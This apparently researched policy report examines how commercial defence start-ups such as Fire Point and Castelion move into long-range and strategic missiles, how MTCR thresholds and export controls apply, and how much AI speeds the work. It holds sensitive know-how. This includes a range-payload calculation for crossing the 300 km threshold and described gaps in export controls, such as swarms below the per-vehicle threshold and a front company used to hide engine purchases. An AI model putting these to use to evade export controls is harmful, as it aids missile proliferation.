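# Commercial defence companies, AI and strategic weapons: how fast capability spreads and which export controls limit it

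## What counts as a strategic weapon, and which rules apply

Commercial defence firms are privately owned companies that develop weapons or military software largely with their own or their investors' money. Many were founded after 2015. Most began with software, sensors or small drones, and some now build cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre in flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Governments have long tried to slow the spread of such weapons, chiefly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods or knowledge to another country. They wrote most of those controls when government factories, or contractors working to government orders, made nearly all the world's missiles.

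### The new companies

A state arsenal builds what its ministry orders. An older contractor such as Lockheed Martin is a private business, but it usually develops a missile after a government has set the requirement and agreed to pay. A commercial defence firm tends to raise capital and build a prototype before it looks for a buyer. Its engineers often start with the software that navigates, recognises targets or coordinates several vehicles, and fit it to airframes that they can change cheaply. They fly early versions, expect some to fail, and put the fixes into the next batch.

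Start-ups in NATO and allied countries raised an estimated $27.1 billion in venture funding through September 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom and Resilience Media cited in UA.News' *Private equity investment in defense technology reaches $4 billion*. 2025 was itself a record year, according to *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Helsing, a German company that began with battlefield AI and now also makes strike drones, raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, according to *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

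Investment does not guarantee that start-ups can produce missiles. An analyst cited by Ruitenberg expected 2026 to be the year in which start-ups had to show investors that they could manufacture at scale. A managing partner at the investment firm Advent warned that valuations rest increasingly on the promise of a technology and less on revenue or orders. Hoffmann (2025), in the non-proliferation course text *Missiles*, writes that missile start-ups claim to match established manufacturers at a lower price and in less time, often by using 3D printing. But the industry needs a great deal of capital and relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey. Hoffmann leaves open whether the ventures will succeed, but adds that success could put missile technology within reach of many more actors.

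### Four routes from conventional strike to strategic capability

The word "strategic" has no agreed legal definition. A workable definition covers any weapon or system that can strike deep into an adversary's territory, carry a nuclear weapon, or affect another state's nuclear forces. Range alone is a poor guide. As Hoffmann notes, "long-range" means something different in Europe, where cities and bases lie close together, than in the Indo-Pacific, and the familiar range categories often reflect political compromises. He prefers to ask whether the missile can hit its target from outside the reach of the defender's weapons. A company that already makes conventional strike weapons can gain strategic capability in four ways.

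The most direct route is to improve delivery by giving a missile more range, more payload (the load it carries) or both, as Ukraine's Fire Point has done with cruise missiles and the American firm Castelion is doing with hypersonic ones. Space companies are close to this capability without having sought it. The MTCR, the regime of missile-supplier states, describes the technology in a space launch vehicle as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. Hoffmann sees no sign that SpaceX or its peers want to build weapons, or that governments would ask them to, but he worries that the civilian sector is training a growing number of people in skills that carry over to missile work.

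The payload route replaces a conventional warhead with a nuclear, chemical or biological one. Engineers must adapt the fuzing system, which sets off the warhead, and may have to rebalance the missile for the new weight. Most importantly, the state needs a warhead that fits, so a missile maker supplies only part of such a weapon. FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that a nuclear warhead has a minimum mass, because a chain reaction needs a certain quantity of fissile material, while chemical and biological agents have no such minimum. A drone too small to lift a nuclear weapon might therefore still carry a chemical or biological agent.

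Large numbers are the route to a strategic weapon that best suits the new firms, since many of them promise cheap mass production. One drone with a small warhead is a tactical weapon, but several thousand, launched together and able to find targets without an operator for each, might do damage on a far larger scale. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that attackers in 2025 fired large salvos to overwhelm air defences. It also finds that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target, more like short-range missiles.

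A company can also affect the nuclear balance without making explosives, by supplying a state's nuclear or missile-defence forces. It might sell satellites that track mobile launchers, software that assigns interceptors to incoming warheads, or the interceptors themselves. Hoffmann sets out the Cold War argument for counting defensive equipment. If a state strikes first and destroys most of its enemy's nuclear weapons, a missile shield might stop the few that remain, so having a shield makes a first strike more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and capped their interceptors at a number too small to block retaliation. The United States left the treaty thirty years later and is now investing in Golden Dome, a missile defence for the American homeland.

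### The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement among supplier states to restrain missile exports, sets a numerical threshold for the first of these routes and, in part, for the second. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) sorts goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and re-entry vehicles (the part that brings the warhead back through the atmosphere), and the production facilities specially designed to make these goods.

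Category I exports face a strong presumption of denial: a government refuses the licence unless it has an exceptional reason to grant it. Before granting one, it must obtain binding assurances from the recipient government and take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. It may never license the export of Category I production facilities. Category II covers complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller load, along with a long list of parts, materials and machines, most of which also have civilian uses. Governments review Category II applications case by case, but the presumption of denial also applies if they judge that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

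The rules define range and payload more strictly than sales brochures do. "Range" means the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air, regardless of any limits the operator or data link imposes. "Payload" means everything aboard that does not help keep the vehicle flying. For a ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle, the payload includes the re-entry vehicle and any decoys as well as the explosive.

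Licensing officers must also account for the trade-off between range and payload. Suppose a manufacturer says its ballistic missile can carry 600 kg for 280 km, which is 20 km short of the Category I range. If the user removes 100 kg of payload, the same motor brings the lighter missile to a higher speed, so it flies further. If it can carry the remaining 500 kg more than 300 km, it may count as Category I.

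A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the design. Without air resistance or the curve of the Earth, the maximum range would be about *v*²/*g*, where *v* is the speed at burnout and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Increasing the range from 280 to 300 km therefore takes only about 3.5% more speed. The rocket equation gives the burnout speed as *v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *u* is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass after the propellant is burned. If the exhaust speed is 2,300 metres per second and the empty missile body weighs 1,000 kg, cutting the load from 600 to 500 kg with the same amount of propellant extends the range from 280 km to about 307 km, which puts the missile in Category I. If the body weighs 2,000 kg, the same cut extends the range to only about 296 km, and the missile stays in Category II.

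MTCR (2017), a handbook for licensing staff, warns of the same problem with small space launchers. A rocket sold to put satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit might be able to carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km.

These thresholds apply to each vehicle separately. A thousand drones that each carry 50 kg for 250 km can deliver 50 tonnes in total, yet each drone falls below both thresholds. The MTCR's main test therefore largely fails to cover strategic capability built from large numbers of smaller drones. Governments also interpret the test for themselves. The United States relaxed its interpretation for a subset of slower drones in 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records, and for drones more broadly in September 2025.

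### The regimes and the laws behind them

In May 2026, the UN's disarmament chief said that no treaty limited the proliferation, acquisition or use of missiles (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*). The US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, which capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, was extended only to February 2026. Five voluntary arrangements remain.

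The G7 countries founded the MTCR in 1987, and it now has 35 members, called partners. By its own account, it imposes no legally binding obligations and has no way to verify compliance. Each partner makes its own licensing decisions, but partners have agreed to consult one another before selling an item that another has refused to export. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members, although China claims to follow the guidelines.

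The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) has 42 participating states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on control lists by consensus, so each has a veto. The WTO describes these decisions as politically binding, but each member applies the lists at its own discretion. According to SIPRI, Russia has blocked several additions to the lists, and a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement.

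The corresponding body for nuclear goods is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began in 1975 after India's 1974 nuclear test. It has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), which keep a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment and a second list of dual-use items. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national legislation.

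The Australia Group, an informal forum set up in 1985, does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. Its 43 members coordinate export controls on precursor chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for making them. It matters to a missile company only where chemical or biological payloads are involved.

Unlike the others, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (2002) controls no exports. Its members send one another annual declarations about their missile programmes and give notice before launches. It has 145 member countries, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). But the code binds them only politically, and it leaves out cruise missiles and drones, as VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) points out. Those are the weapons that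 most commercial firms make.

National and European laws make export controls legally binding. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover items on the US Munitions List, which includes most missiles and armed drones. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department, cover dual-use goods and less sensitive military items. A company that breaks either set of rules faces fines, and its staff can go to prison. The European Union has its own binding dual-use regulation. In September 2025, the European Commission extended that regulation's control list to quantum technology, advanced computing circuits and other items that Russia had kept off the multilateral lists (WorldECR, 2025).

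Control lists lag behind technology, so most of these laws also contain a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what. The MTCR has required its partners to have one since 2003. Under its guidelines, an exporter needs permission if the authorities warn that the goods may be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether a licence is necessary.

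States also have binding duties that affect companies indirectly. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to maintain export controls on weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. For payloads, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons restrict what a member government may make or acquire, as well as what it may sell.

### Building at home and selling abroad

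Apart from those payload treaties, nearly all of these rules concern goods that leave a country. The MTCR guidelines apply to transfers "beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control". A company that designs a 2,000 km missile, builds it from domestic parts and sells it to its own defence ministry has made no such transfer and needs no export licence. Its own government decides whether it may proceed, through contracts, explosives permits and access to test ranges. That government may well be the customer that wants the missile. Export controls can still affect the company at three points.

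Export controls can apply first to imported inputs. Few new missile makers produce everything themselves, and Category II includes small jet engines, gyroscopes, propellant ingredients and the machines that wind rocket casings from fibre. If a supplier is abroad, its government can refuse the export licence or set conditions on where the finished weapon may go. This restricts American firms less than firms in smaller economies, which often cannot find these things at home, as an American firm mostly can. Missile makers can also use substitutes. Hoffmann cites reports that Russia, cut off from Western components, has put gyroscopes from tractors and other farm machinery into the guidance units of its ballistic missiles, probably with some loss of quality.

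Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as hardware. The MTCR annex counts instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting as "technical assistance", so a joint venture with a foreign partner may need a licence before anyone ships a part. In the United States, an engineer who shows controlled design data to a colleague of foreign nationality, even in the company's own offices, has made a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, explain the two MTCR categories in that context. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

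Commercial defence companies are most exposed in their sales abroad. Investors expect growth, and one defence ministry may not buy enough to provide it. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion at a Washington think tank, Kari Bingen said that US officials do not want to be the sole or main customer of these firms, and that some start-ups risk failing without foreign revenue. Refusing an export licence can therefore slow a company's next weapon, even though it does nothing about the last one. This leverage weakens when the home government buys in bulk. Restricting exports also has a drawback, which Bingen and her colleague Tom Karako both stressed. While American firms waited for permission, China, Turkey and Iran became the leading exporters of armed drones.

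## Companies that have moved into long-range or strategic weapons since 2022

Fire Point in Kyiv and Castelion in California both started in the autumn of 2022. Fire Point flew its first drone within about three months, and within four years it had used a cruise missile and a short-range ballistic missile in combat. Castelion flew a hypersonic test vehicle after sixteen months and by September 2026 had a US Navy order worth up to $200 million, but its missile has not yet entered service.

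A company can make such records look better by counting from the start of a project instead of from its founding, or by describing a simple test vehicle as a missile. The time from founding to first flight is the fairest measure for comparing companies, but after a first flight there is still a long way to go before an army can order the weapon by the hundred.

### Fire Point's drone and cruise missile

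Fire Point's three leaders came from outside the arms industry. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fire Point's large missiles and contracts* (2026), one was a film producer, one an IT entrepreneur and one the owner of an architectural business. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the founders bought drones for army units and thought the prices were far too high. They set up the company in October or November 2022, according to the Kyiv Post, to build a drone that could carry 50 kg for 800 km.

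The result was the FP-1, a fixed-wing one-way attack drone. Denys Shtilerman, the owner and chief designer, said in *From FP-1 to FP-7*, published by the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, that the first prototype flew in January 2023, the design passed certification in May, and the first production contract, for 200 drones, came that autumn. Ukrainska Pravda dates the first combat mission to September 2023. About a dozen people did the early work, and Shtilerman used his own money to pay for development and testing, which cost about $2 million.

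Government money then turned Fire Point from a small workshop into a large manufacturer. At the end of 2024 the Ukrainian state placed an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Output rose from hundreds of drones to tens of thousands, and by January 2026 the company employed around 3,700 people. Ukrainian law let it add a profit of up to 25% to its costs and reinvest it. Foreign governments paid for the FP-1 contracts under the "Danish model", in which allies finance weapons that Ukrainian factories make for Ukrainian forces. The Kyiv Independent attributes the firm's growth to Western money and political privileges. Rumours tied it to a businessman at the centre of a corruption inquiry, but Ukrainska Pravda found no direct evidence of a corrupt link.

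Iryna Terekh, the chief executive, told Janes in June 2026 that the FP-1 and the shorter-range FP-2 carried out around 60% of Ukraine's deep strikes inside Russia. Reports earlier in the year put the FP-1's maximum range at 1,600 km, while Janes gives 2,700 km, with a payload of up to 60 kg. The higher figure may refer to a longer-range version, or the two figures may assume different payloads. Both ranges are far beyond the MTCR's 300 km threshold, but the drone's light payload keeps it in Category II.

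The FP-5 Flamingo is a much bigger step, a 14-metre cruise missile with a claimed range of 3,000 km and a 1,150 kg warhead. Both figures put it in Category I. According to Resilience Media, Terekh told Politico that the programme went from idea to first battlefield tests in under nine months. Fire Point has not given a date for the first flight, but Associated Press reporters who visited the factory in August 2025 wrote that the company had completed testing that year (*This Ukrainian startup makes drones and soon, cruise missiles*, Arab News). The first flight therefore came less than three years after the company was founded.

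Fire Point saved time by reusing Soviet hardware. Its engineers started from the airframe of the Tu-141, a Soviet reconnaissance drone, for which they had only part of the design documents. They simplified the airframe after concluding that they could not copy it in large numbers. They bought second-hand AI-25TL engines, which came from training aircraft and were available in the hundreds on the world market. A worn engine is good enough for a missile because it has to run for only a few hours on a one-way flight.

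That choice also left the company's engine supply open to interference from foreign governments. Many of the engines are in neutral countries, where Russian diplomats have tried to block sales, sometimes successfully. According to Ukrainska Pravda, Fire Point first showed the missile at an exhibition through Milanion, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, so that sellers would not connect the engine purchases with Ukraine. Fire Point is developing a replacement engine at a similar price.

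The Flamingo appeared quickly, but how well it works is less certain. The Associated Press cited independent experts for its range, payload and accuracy, reportedly within 14 metres of the target, but described no test that would support these figures. At a Fire Point press conference in November 2025, a spokesman for Ukraine's General Staff called the missile experimental and said it still needed refinement before mass production. A person involved in its development told Ukrainska Pravda that the missile's size makes it clearly visible on radar and an easy target. Its record has since improved, and UNITED24 Media links Flamingo strikes to several Russian military sites, including the Votkinsk plant, which makes ballistic missiles, and the Kapustin Yar test range. These strikes are better evidence of long range than advertised figures, but they do not show how many missiles Russia shot down.

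### Fire Point's ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early, coasts along a high arc and arrives much faster than a drone. Only about a dozen states can make one, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Glavcom's *Україна наблизилася до створення далекобійної балістики*. Fire Point launched its first ballistic missile, the FP-7, for the first time on 27 February 2026, three years and four months after the company began. President Zelensky announced its first combat use on 1 October, and Glavcom identifies the target as a Russian S-400 air-defence system in occupied territory.

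In September 2026 Terekh said that the ballistic programme was less than two years old and that similar projects had never taken less than fifteen years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Fire Point Says Its 850-Km FP-9 Ballistic Missile Is Entering the Final*. That pace is impressive, but the comparison overstates the achievement because the FP-7 is not a new design. Colonel Serhii Musiienko, who heads missile forces and artillery at the General Staff, described it on 2 December 2026 as an analogue of the 48N6, the interceptor fired by the Soviet S-300 air-defence system. Russia already fires near-identical missiles at ground targets. NV's *Ukraine’s FP-7 ballistic missile still not in mass production* (2026) reports Musiienko as saying that the manufacturer chose this route to avoid the cost and delay of starting from scratch.

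The FP-7 carries up to 200 kg for about 250 km, which is below the MTCR's 300 km threshold. Terekh has also given its range as 300 km, which would put it in Category II. Ukraine's paperwork describes it as an unmanned aerial vehicle. According to NV, the authorities approved it under the simplified procedure for drones to speed up its entry into service and make foreign components easier to obtain. This label doesn't affect its MTCR category, but it shows that a company's choice of paperwork can ease the supply of imported parts.

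Combat use has not yet led to mass production. Musiienko said that the army had not received the quantities Fire Point had promised, and that he hoped for working Ukrainian ballistic missiles in the first half of 2027. Asked how effective the FP-7 was, the colonel replied that he wished there were something to show. According to Obozrevatel's *Було б що показувати*, the missile had by then been used in combat at least twice, with no official account of the damage.

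Fire Point's own designer, Shtilerman, has questioned the economics of its FP-7 ballistic missile. He said in October 2026 that delivering 200 kg of explosive over 300 km costs about $600,000 with an FP-7 and about $50,000 by other means, as Channel 24's *Дістане до Москви* reports. He wants to fit the missile with a cluster warhead, which still needs official approval. But in an interview reported in UNN's *Fire Point is already producing weapons that do not require Starlink*, Terekh said that the FP-7 could hit Russian mobile missile launchers, which have time to move away before a slower drone arrives.

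The FP-9 would be Fire Point's first ballistic missile with strategic reach. The company claims that it can carry 800 kg for 850 km or slightly more, far enough to hit Moscow. This would make it a Category I system. Its schedule has slipped, though so far by months and not years:

- In June 2026 the company planned to begin flight tests over the summer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine's Fire Point aims to produce ballistic missile interceptor by year-end*.
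- On 26 August, NV (2026) reported that the tests would start shortly and that the missile would make its combat debut in the autumn.
- At the end of October, Shtilerman said that the missile was in its final tests.
- In late November the company expected combat use within weeks, according to UNIAN's *FP-7 and FP-9 Can Strike Targets Hundreds of Kilometers Inside Russia*.
- On 2 December there had still been no combat use, as Obozrevatel noted, and the promised autumn was over.

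At the start of December 2026, the FP-9 was still in late testing. Nearly everything known about it comes from Fire Point. Musiienko declined to comment on its progress and said that only the manufacturer had the information. Zelensky told Reuters in October that he had called the company to ask where his FP-9 was, and he has a strong interest in Russia believing that the missile is nearly ready.

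### Castelion's hypersonic missile

Castelion's founders, Bryon Hargis, Sean Pitt and Andrew Kreitz, worked on sales, government programmes and finance at SpaceX until they left in November 2022. More than fifty investors turned them down before Lavrock Ventures invested $2 million in April 2023, according to OODA Loop. They won their first government contract, worth $5 million, within a month of that investment.

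According to Castelion's *About Us* page, the company mixed its first propellant in June 2023 and fired its first rocket motor in August. Its engineers began designing a hypersonic test vehicle late that year and flew it in the Mojave Desert less than four months later. The Times of San Diego, which carried the Reuters report, dates the flight to 9 March 2024. By December 2025 the company had made more than 25 test flights, 21 of them that year.

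Castelion builds cheap hardware, flies it often and changes it between flights, so its first flight marks the start of development, and the vehicle flown was not the weapon that the US military has since ordered. Its product, Blackbeard, is a hypersonic strike missile launched from aircraft or trucks. On 18 September 2026 a Navy F/A-18 flew with two Blackbeard test articles in Maryland but released neither, according to The Vanguard USA's *Blackbeard hypersonic missile shown leaving truck launcher*. In October Castelion published what appears to be the first picture of a Blackbeard leaving a ground launcher.

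In May 2026, before testing was finished, Castelion and the Pentagon agreed a framework for at least 500 missiles a year. The guarantee takes effect only when testing and validation are complete, according to the company's announcement (Castelion, 2026). The Pentagon would then sign a two-year contract, with options for up to five years, and it is seeking authority and money to buy more than 12,000 missiles over that period. Castelion raised $1 billion from investors in August (Singsit, 2026, *Castelion raises $1bn to scale Blackbeard missile and advanced weapons*).

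The Navy awarded Castelion nearly $50 million in February 2026 and $23.4 million in June for pre-production missiles. In September it placed an order worth up to $200 million, according to Military Times' *US Navy awards defense startup $200 million for Blackbeard hypersonic missile* (2026). In 2024 the Navy had cancelled its previous air-launched hypersonic programme, in which Raytheon and Lockheed Martin competed, for lack of money. Castelion was therefore offering a low-cost missile when the Navy needed a replacement.

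Budget and contract figures are also consistent with the claim that Blackbeard costs less than half a million dollars. The Navy's 2027 budget request includes $156 million for 353 missiles, or about $442,000 each. If the September order's full $200 million goes to the 444 missiles mentioned in contract notices, the price is about $450,000 each. Both figures depend on planned production at a New Mexico factory that should open in early 2027, so the true cost will become clear only when the factory is producing at volume.

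Whether Blackbeard is a strategic weapon depends on its range, which the government has not disclosed. Military Times repeats a trade report of 200 nautical miles, about 370 km. A less well-sourced article, SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Testing A New Hypersonic Missile On The F/A-18*, gives about 500 miles, or 800 km, but describes the figure as uncertain. The payload is not public either. With a range of 370 km and a warhead lighter than 500 kg, the missile would fall into Category II and be a fast tactical weapon. It could still reach important air defences and command posts near a coast, and its speed would leave the defender little time to identify its payload.

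### A Chinese price claim and an Indian transfer

Lingkong Tianxing, a private Beijing company founded in 2018, moved into missiles from civilian aerospace. It had been working on a very fast passenger aircraft when it publicised the YKJ-1000, a hypersonic missile with a claimed range of 500 to 1,300 km, in November 2025. The company said the missile costs about a tenth as much as such weapons usually do because it uses cheap civilian-grade materials.

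The price is the claim most open to doubt. A quoted price may cover the airframe and motor but leave out the seeker, the warhead and years of development, and a first price is often based on large orders that have not been placed. Launch footage can prove that a booster works, but not that the missile can survive the heat of a long hypersonic flight, manoeuvre and hit a target 1,300 km away. Cheap materials are most likely to fail from heat, because the air around the nose and leading edges of a hypersonic vehicle can get hot enough to soften ordinary metals. The company did not disclose the payload, so the missile could fall into either MTCR category.

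The Chinese case shows that a civilian vehicle programme can lead to a weapon. The missile appeared publicly seven years after the company was founded, but engineers spent much of that time on propulsion, control and heat protection for a passenger craft. Seven years therefore overstates how long the missile took, though counting only from the start of the missile project would leave out the period when the engineers did most of their learning.

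In August 2026 India's government decided to transfer missile designs from the state to private companies. This lets the companies skip almost all of the early learning, because state engineers have already found out through failed tests which airframe, motor and guidance system work together. The companies still have to learn to manufacture the missiles to a consistent standard, which is difficult. Drawings do not convey tacit knowledge, so a transfer tends to go faster when the original engineers help.

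A company that receives a complete missile design could produce a long-range missile very soon after its founding, but that speed would not be evidence of what private firms can invent. Because a transfer within India involves no export, the MTCR, which India joined in 2016, does not restrict it. But as more companies hold a complete design, more of them have a commercial reason to look for buyers abroad.

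### What the AI-centred firms have built

Unlike Fire Point and Castelion, which make missiles, Anduril, Helsing and Palantir built their businesses on software, much of it AI, and then moved towards strategic weapons.

Anduril has gone furthest into hardware. The American company began in 2017 with surveillance towers that detect people and vehicles automatically. In 2023 it acquired Adranos, a maker of solid rocket motors, and in January 2025 the US Defense Department awarded it $14.3 million to expand motor production. Many missile programmes compete for motors from a few suppliers, so an extra source can speed up work on other companies' weapons as well as Anduril's own.

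In September 2024 Anduril unveiled the Barracuda family of small cruise missiles. It advertises a range of more than 500 nautical miles (about 930 km) and a payload of about 45 kg for the largest, the Barracuda-500. The US Air Force and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit supported a version through a programme for cheap test vehicles. The range is strategic in many regions, but the payload is about a tenth of the Category I threshold and one twenty-fifth of the Flamingo's warhead. Anduril's software can coordinate several vehicles, so a buyer would probably use the missile in large groups. Anduril has also moved towards missile defence, and news reports in late 2025 named it among the companies with US Space Force prototype contracts for orbital interceptors. If these worked in large numbers, they would affect another state's nuclear forces more directly than any Barracuda could.

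Helsing, founded in 2021, announced its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024. The HX-2 is a battlefield weapon with a range of about 100 km, well below the 300 km line, and uses AI to find and follow targets when jamming cuts the operator's link. Helsing has also shown a design for an uncrewed combat jet, which would have a longer range, but the design is not evidence that the company has that capability.

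Palantir, which makes no missiles, is relevant to strategic weapons because its software gathers data and helps commanders choose targets. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence and marks possible targets for people to review. The US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven in 2024. Maven is used for conventional targeting, but similar software could help a military find mobile nuclear launchers. In 2021 Palantir also won a contract from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads, for a platform to analyse safety data. Such software helps manage the nuclear complex but does not issue or transmit launch orders.

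Fire Point has the longest-range heavy missile used in combat of any of these companies, and it does not present itself as an AI company.

### Years from founding to first flight

The table counts Fire Point from the start of November 2022 and Castelion from the month its founders left SpaceX. "Company" in the last column means that the manufacturer is the only source for the fact.

| Weapon | Company and first product | First flight | Years from founding | First order | Range and payload | MTCR category | Basis |
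|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-1 drone | Fire Point, 2022; FP-1 drone | January 2023 | 0.2 | Autumn 2023, 200 drones | Up to 2,700 km; up to 60 kg | II | Company for founding, flight, order and performance |
| FP-5 Flamingo | Fire Point | By August 2025 | Under 2.8 | Not disclosed | 3,000 km; 1,150 kg | I | Company for dates; outside experts cited by the Associated Press for performance |
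| FP-7 | Fire Point | 27 February 2026 | 3.3 | Not disclosed | 250 to 300 km; up to 200 kg | None at 250 km; II at 300 km | Company for flight and performance; government for combat use |
| FP-9 | Fire Point | Planned for after 26 August 2026 | At least 3.8 | Not disclosed | 850 km; 800 kg | I | Company throughout |
| Blackbeard | Castelion, 2022; hypersonic test vehicles | 9 March 2024, test vehicle only | 1.3 | May 2023 for research; 2026 for missiles | About 370 km reported; payload not disclosed | Probably II | Company for flight; government for orders; trade press for range |
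| YKJ-1000 | Lingkong Tianxing, 2018; high-speed aircraft | By November 2025 | Up to 7 | Not disclosed | 500 to 1,300 km; payload not disclosed | At least II | Company throughout |

Fire Point's intervals lengthen as the weapons become harder to build. The drone took about two months to fly, the cruise missile under three years and the first ballistic missile more than three. This is partly because one company built them in sequence. Development time from the start of each project is a better guide to difficulty, and by that measure the gap is narrower. The drone took a few months, the cruise missile under nine by Terekh's account, and the FP-7 up to seventeen, since its programme began no earlier than the autumn of 2024.

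Development costs rose proportionally more than development time between the FP-1 drone and the FP-7 ballistic missile. Terekh puts spending on the FP-7 at about $200 million, including preparation for production, which is a hundred times what the FP-1 cost to develop. A few founders could pay for the drone from their savings, but the missile needed the profits of a company that already had a very large state order.

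The FP-1 was first used in combat eight months after its first flight, and the FP-7 seven months after its own. War shortens this stage because an army at war will accept an unfinished missile, while a peacetime buyer usually waits. Castelion's first vehicle flew in March 2024, and more than two and a half years later the US military still had not put Blackbeard into service.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

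AI could speed up these companies' work. AI inside the weapon could replace an expensive seeker or a skilled operator, and AI tools could help engineers write code, run simulations and search the technical literature. There is little public evidence of either use at the companies that have moved fastest.

The Flamingo's published specifications list inertial guidance, which tracks the missile's own movements, along with satellite navigation and an antenna that resists jamming. Established missile makers used all of these long before modern AI. UNN quotes Terekh as saying that Fire Point prioritises navigation without any external signal and has found a way to strike deep inside Russia without satellite communications. She did not explain how. One possible method is matching camera images to a stored map. AI could help with this, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part AI plays.

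A ballistic missile like the FP-7 needs AI less because it flies a path that engineers can calculate in advance, usually towards a fixed point. Castelion builds its own flight computers, but it credits its pace of development to frequent testing and to making its own motors and parts. AI matters most for weapons like the HX-2, which must recognise a moving target without help, and for large groups of drones that divide targets among themselves.

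The dates are also evidence against AI as an explanation for the early work. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the FP-1 flew within about two months. Castelion's first test vehicle flew in March 2024, when language models could do far less engineering than they can now. Terekh named YouTube and Google as sources of technical ideas, including for the booster that launches the drone, but said the company also needed its own chemists and experiments. AI may have helped more with later weapons. Engineers who worked on the FP-9 in 2026 had much stronger AI tools than those who designed the FP-1, but Fire Point has published nothing showing how much time these tools saved.

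There is much clearer evidence that Fire Point and Castelion, though young, rely on expertise developed elsewhere, much of it decades old. Fire Point's FP-7 follows the design of a Soviet interceptor, and its Flamingo draws on a Soviet airframe and flies on Soviet engines. The company also hired staff from struggling industrial companies and a former machine-tool maker. Castelion's engineers include people who spent a decade or more on SpaceX rockets and flight computers, and its head of seeker development had spent fifteen years designing missile seekers for Raytheon and L3Harris.

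State demand drove most of the growth that followed. Fire Point's large missiles came after the late-2024 order, and UNITED24 Media reports that drone sales paid for the Flamingo. Castelion drew more on private capital. It had raised nearly $450 million before its $1 billion round, while its US government contracts came to more than $500 million, according to UA.News' *US Navy awards Castelion up to $200m Blackbeard contract*. But investors are unlikely to have put in so much without the prospect of Pentagon orders, because any other buyer would legally need US government approval to buy the missile.

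Cheap parts and loose standards account for the rest, and Fire Point is the clearest example. It builds the FP-1 drone from simple civilian materials, relies little on highly skilled labour and sells the drone for about $55,000. A rival manufacturer compared the FP-1 to a basic Soviet-era hatchback that does its job. This method suits drones because losing some matters little. It works less well for ballistic missiles because a small flaw in the motor can destroy the missile, which may be one reason the FP-7 has been slower to reach mass production.

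Comparison with established programmes supports this reading but does not prove it. Lockheed Martin has worked on Dark Eagle, a US Army hypersonic weapon, since 2017, and it is three years behind schedule, according to a UA.News summary of a profile in Fortune. However, Dark Eagle is a larger system with a longer reach, and it has already taken part in exercises abroad. Small companies are also not always quick. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) presented a hypersonic test flight with the start-up Hypersonix as an example of rapid work, but the launch came just over 29 months after the launch contract. Castelion took sixteen months from its founding to a test launch, with a simpler vehicle and its own motors.

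### The missing failures

These companies are known because they succeeded, or at least got far enough to attract a contract and media coverage. A start-up that ran out of money before its first launch rarely leaves a public record, and one that failed inside a classified programme leaves none. Nobody has published a full list of private companies that have tried to build long-range missiles since 2022.

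Without that list, the success rate is unknown. If Fire Point and Castelion were two of five serious attempts, governments should expect many more private missile makers. If they were two of a hundred, most attempts would pose no proliferation risk, and it would be more useful to ask why these two succeeded. Castelion itself nearly failed, since more than fifty investors turned it down before one agreed.

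The missing cases also make the timings look too short. Suppose ten companies start in the same year, two fly a missile after two years, three after eight, and five never do. An observer who looks after four years sees only the first two and reports an average of two years. Similarly, the FP-9's founding-to-flight time will be recorded only if the missile flies. The figures in the table are therefore close to the fastest that companies have managed under favourable conditions, and a poor guide to how long the next start-up will take.

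There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Fire Point had a war, foreign money, Soviet designs and a president who promoted its products abroad. Castelion had SpaceX veterans, American capital and a Navy with a gap in its arsenal. Neither case shows how fast a company would move without a government willing to back it. Testing that would require firms with similar engineers and money but no government customer, and such firms seldom get as far as a launch.

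## What slows a new missile maker, and what AI changes

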